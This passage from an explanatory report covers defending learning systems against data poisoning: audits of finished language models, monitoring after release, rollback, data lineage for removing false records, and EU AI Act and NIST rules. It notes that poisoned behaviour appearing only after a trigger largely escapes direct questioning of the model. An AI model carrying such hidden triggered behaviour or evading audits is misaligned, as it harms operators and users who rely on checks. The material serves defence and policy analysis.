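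Draganov and colleagues tested whether audits of a finished language model could detect poisoning that data filters had missed. When they questioned the model directly, a second model flagged something suspicious in every evaluation of the standard attack. But it also did so in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model, so a flag can justify a closer look but does not prove that anyone poisoned the data. An automated auditing tool gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questioning was also much less effective when the unwanted behaviour appeared only after a trigger.

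### Monitoring after release

A manipulated version that passes every check may still be detected in use. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should expect attacks on language-model products and keep logs that help them investigate. The threats they list include manipulated feedback and the poisoning of live data. They exclude attacks during training, but a false rating submitted while the product is in use takes effect when the company retrains, so it is both a live attack and a training attack. They do not test whether monitoring would catch such ratings.

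Monitoring has caught other kinds of abuse. Bursztein describes how Google noticed people using its cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency, often through stolen accounts or payment cards. Mining changes how heavily a machine runs, so it stood out. A cancelled order has no comparable sign. O'Reilly suggests counting similar requests over a given period and sending unusual clusters to a person. That could reveal 33 new orders of one type in a month that normally brings 400, but probably not if the rival spread them over a year.

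### Rollback and removal

When engineers find a problem, they can go back to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but users then lose whatever the newer version did better. Bursztein recommends setting up controls in advance that let staff delay or stop processing while they investigate.

Rollback fully removes a manipulation only if the earlier version is clean. Suppose the shop discovers the slow attack in the twelfth month, when the estimate has just reached 15 per cent. Going back one version lowers the estimate to 14.5 per cent and lifts the prepayment rule, but that version was trained on 363 of the 396 false orders. If the shop then retrains on the same records, the estimate returns to 15 per cent. To remove the manipulation entirely through rollback, the shop would have to return to a version from before the attack and lose what the model learned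 from a year of genuine orders.

A lasting repair requires removing the false records and retraining the model. To do this, engineers need data lineage, which tracks each record's provenance and the versions of the model that learned from it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend keeping auditable records of what data was used and where it came from. Without such records, the shop could not work backwards from the model's parameters to the rival's orders.

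The engineers also have to decide which records to remove. Suppose they suspect new accounts and delete every cancellation from them. In the monthly example, this removes all 33 false cancellations but also 12 of the 32 genuine ones. The estimate falls to 20 of 388, or 5.2 per cent, well below the true rate of 8 per cent. Deleting completed orders from those accounts as well would avoid part of this bias but discard more honest data.

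The longer a manipulation goes unnoticed, the more work it takes to repair. If each version is an adjustment of the previous one, engineers have to return to the last clean version and repeat every later update, or about 144 updates per month on Cursor's five-hour cycle. They also can't simply reuse all the later data, because users were reacting to versions that the false records had already altered.

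### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both feedback loops and poisoning in systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers of such systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that result. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. The article does not prescribe a particular defence or specify what share of false records a system must withstand.

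These duties do not apply yet because lawmakers postponed them in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after release, including a template, by 2 September 2027. For some systems, the new rules let the EU's AI Office order companies to keep data and documents that it needs to check compliance, which could preserve the lineage needed for a later repair.

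Article 15 will not cover many of the systems that people try to manipulate. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so the article's duties would not normally apply to a bank's fraud detector like the one Paladini and colleagues simulated.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy applies to a wider range of systems, but it is voluntary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur, and describes ways to reduce the damage. It gives engineers a shared vocabulary and a list of attacks to consider, but does not specify how many accounts the shop should trust or how long it should keep its records. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical guidance for each stage of an AI system's development.
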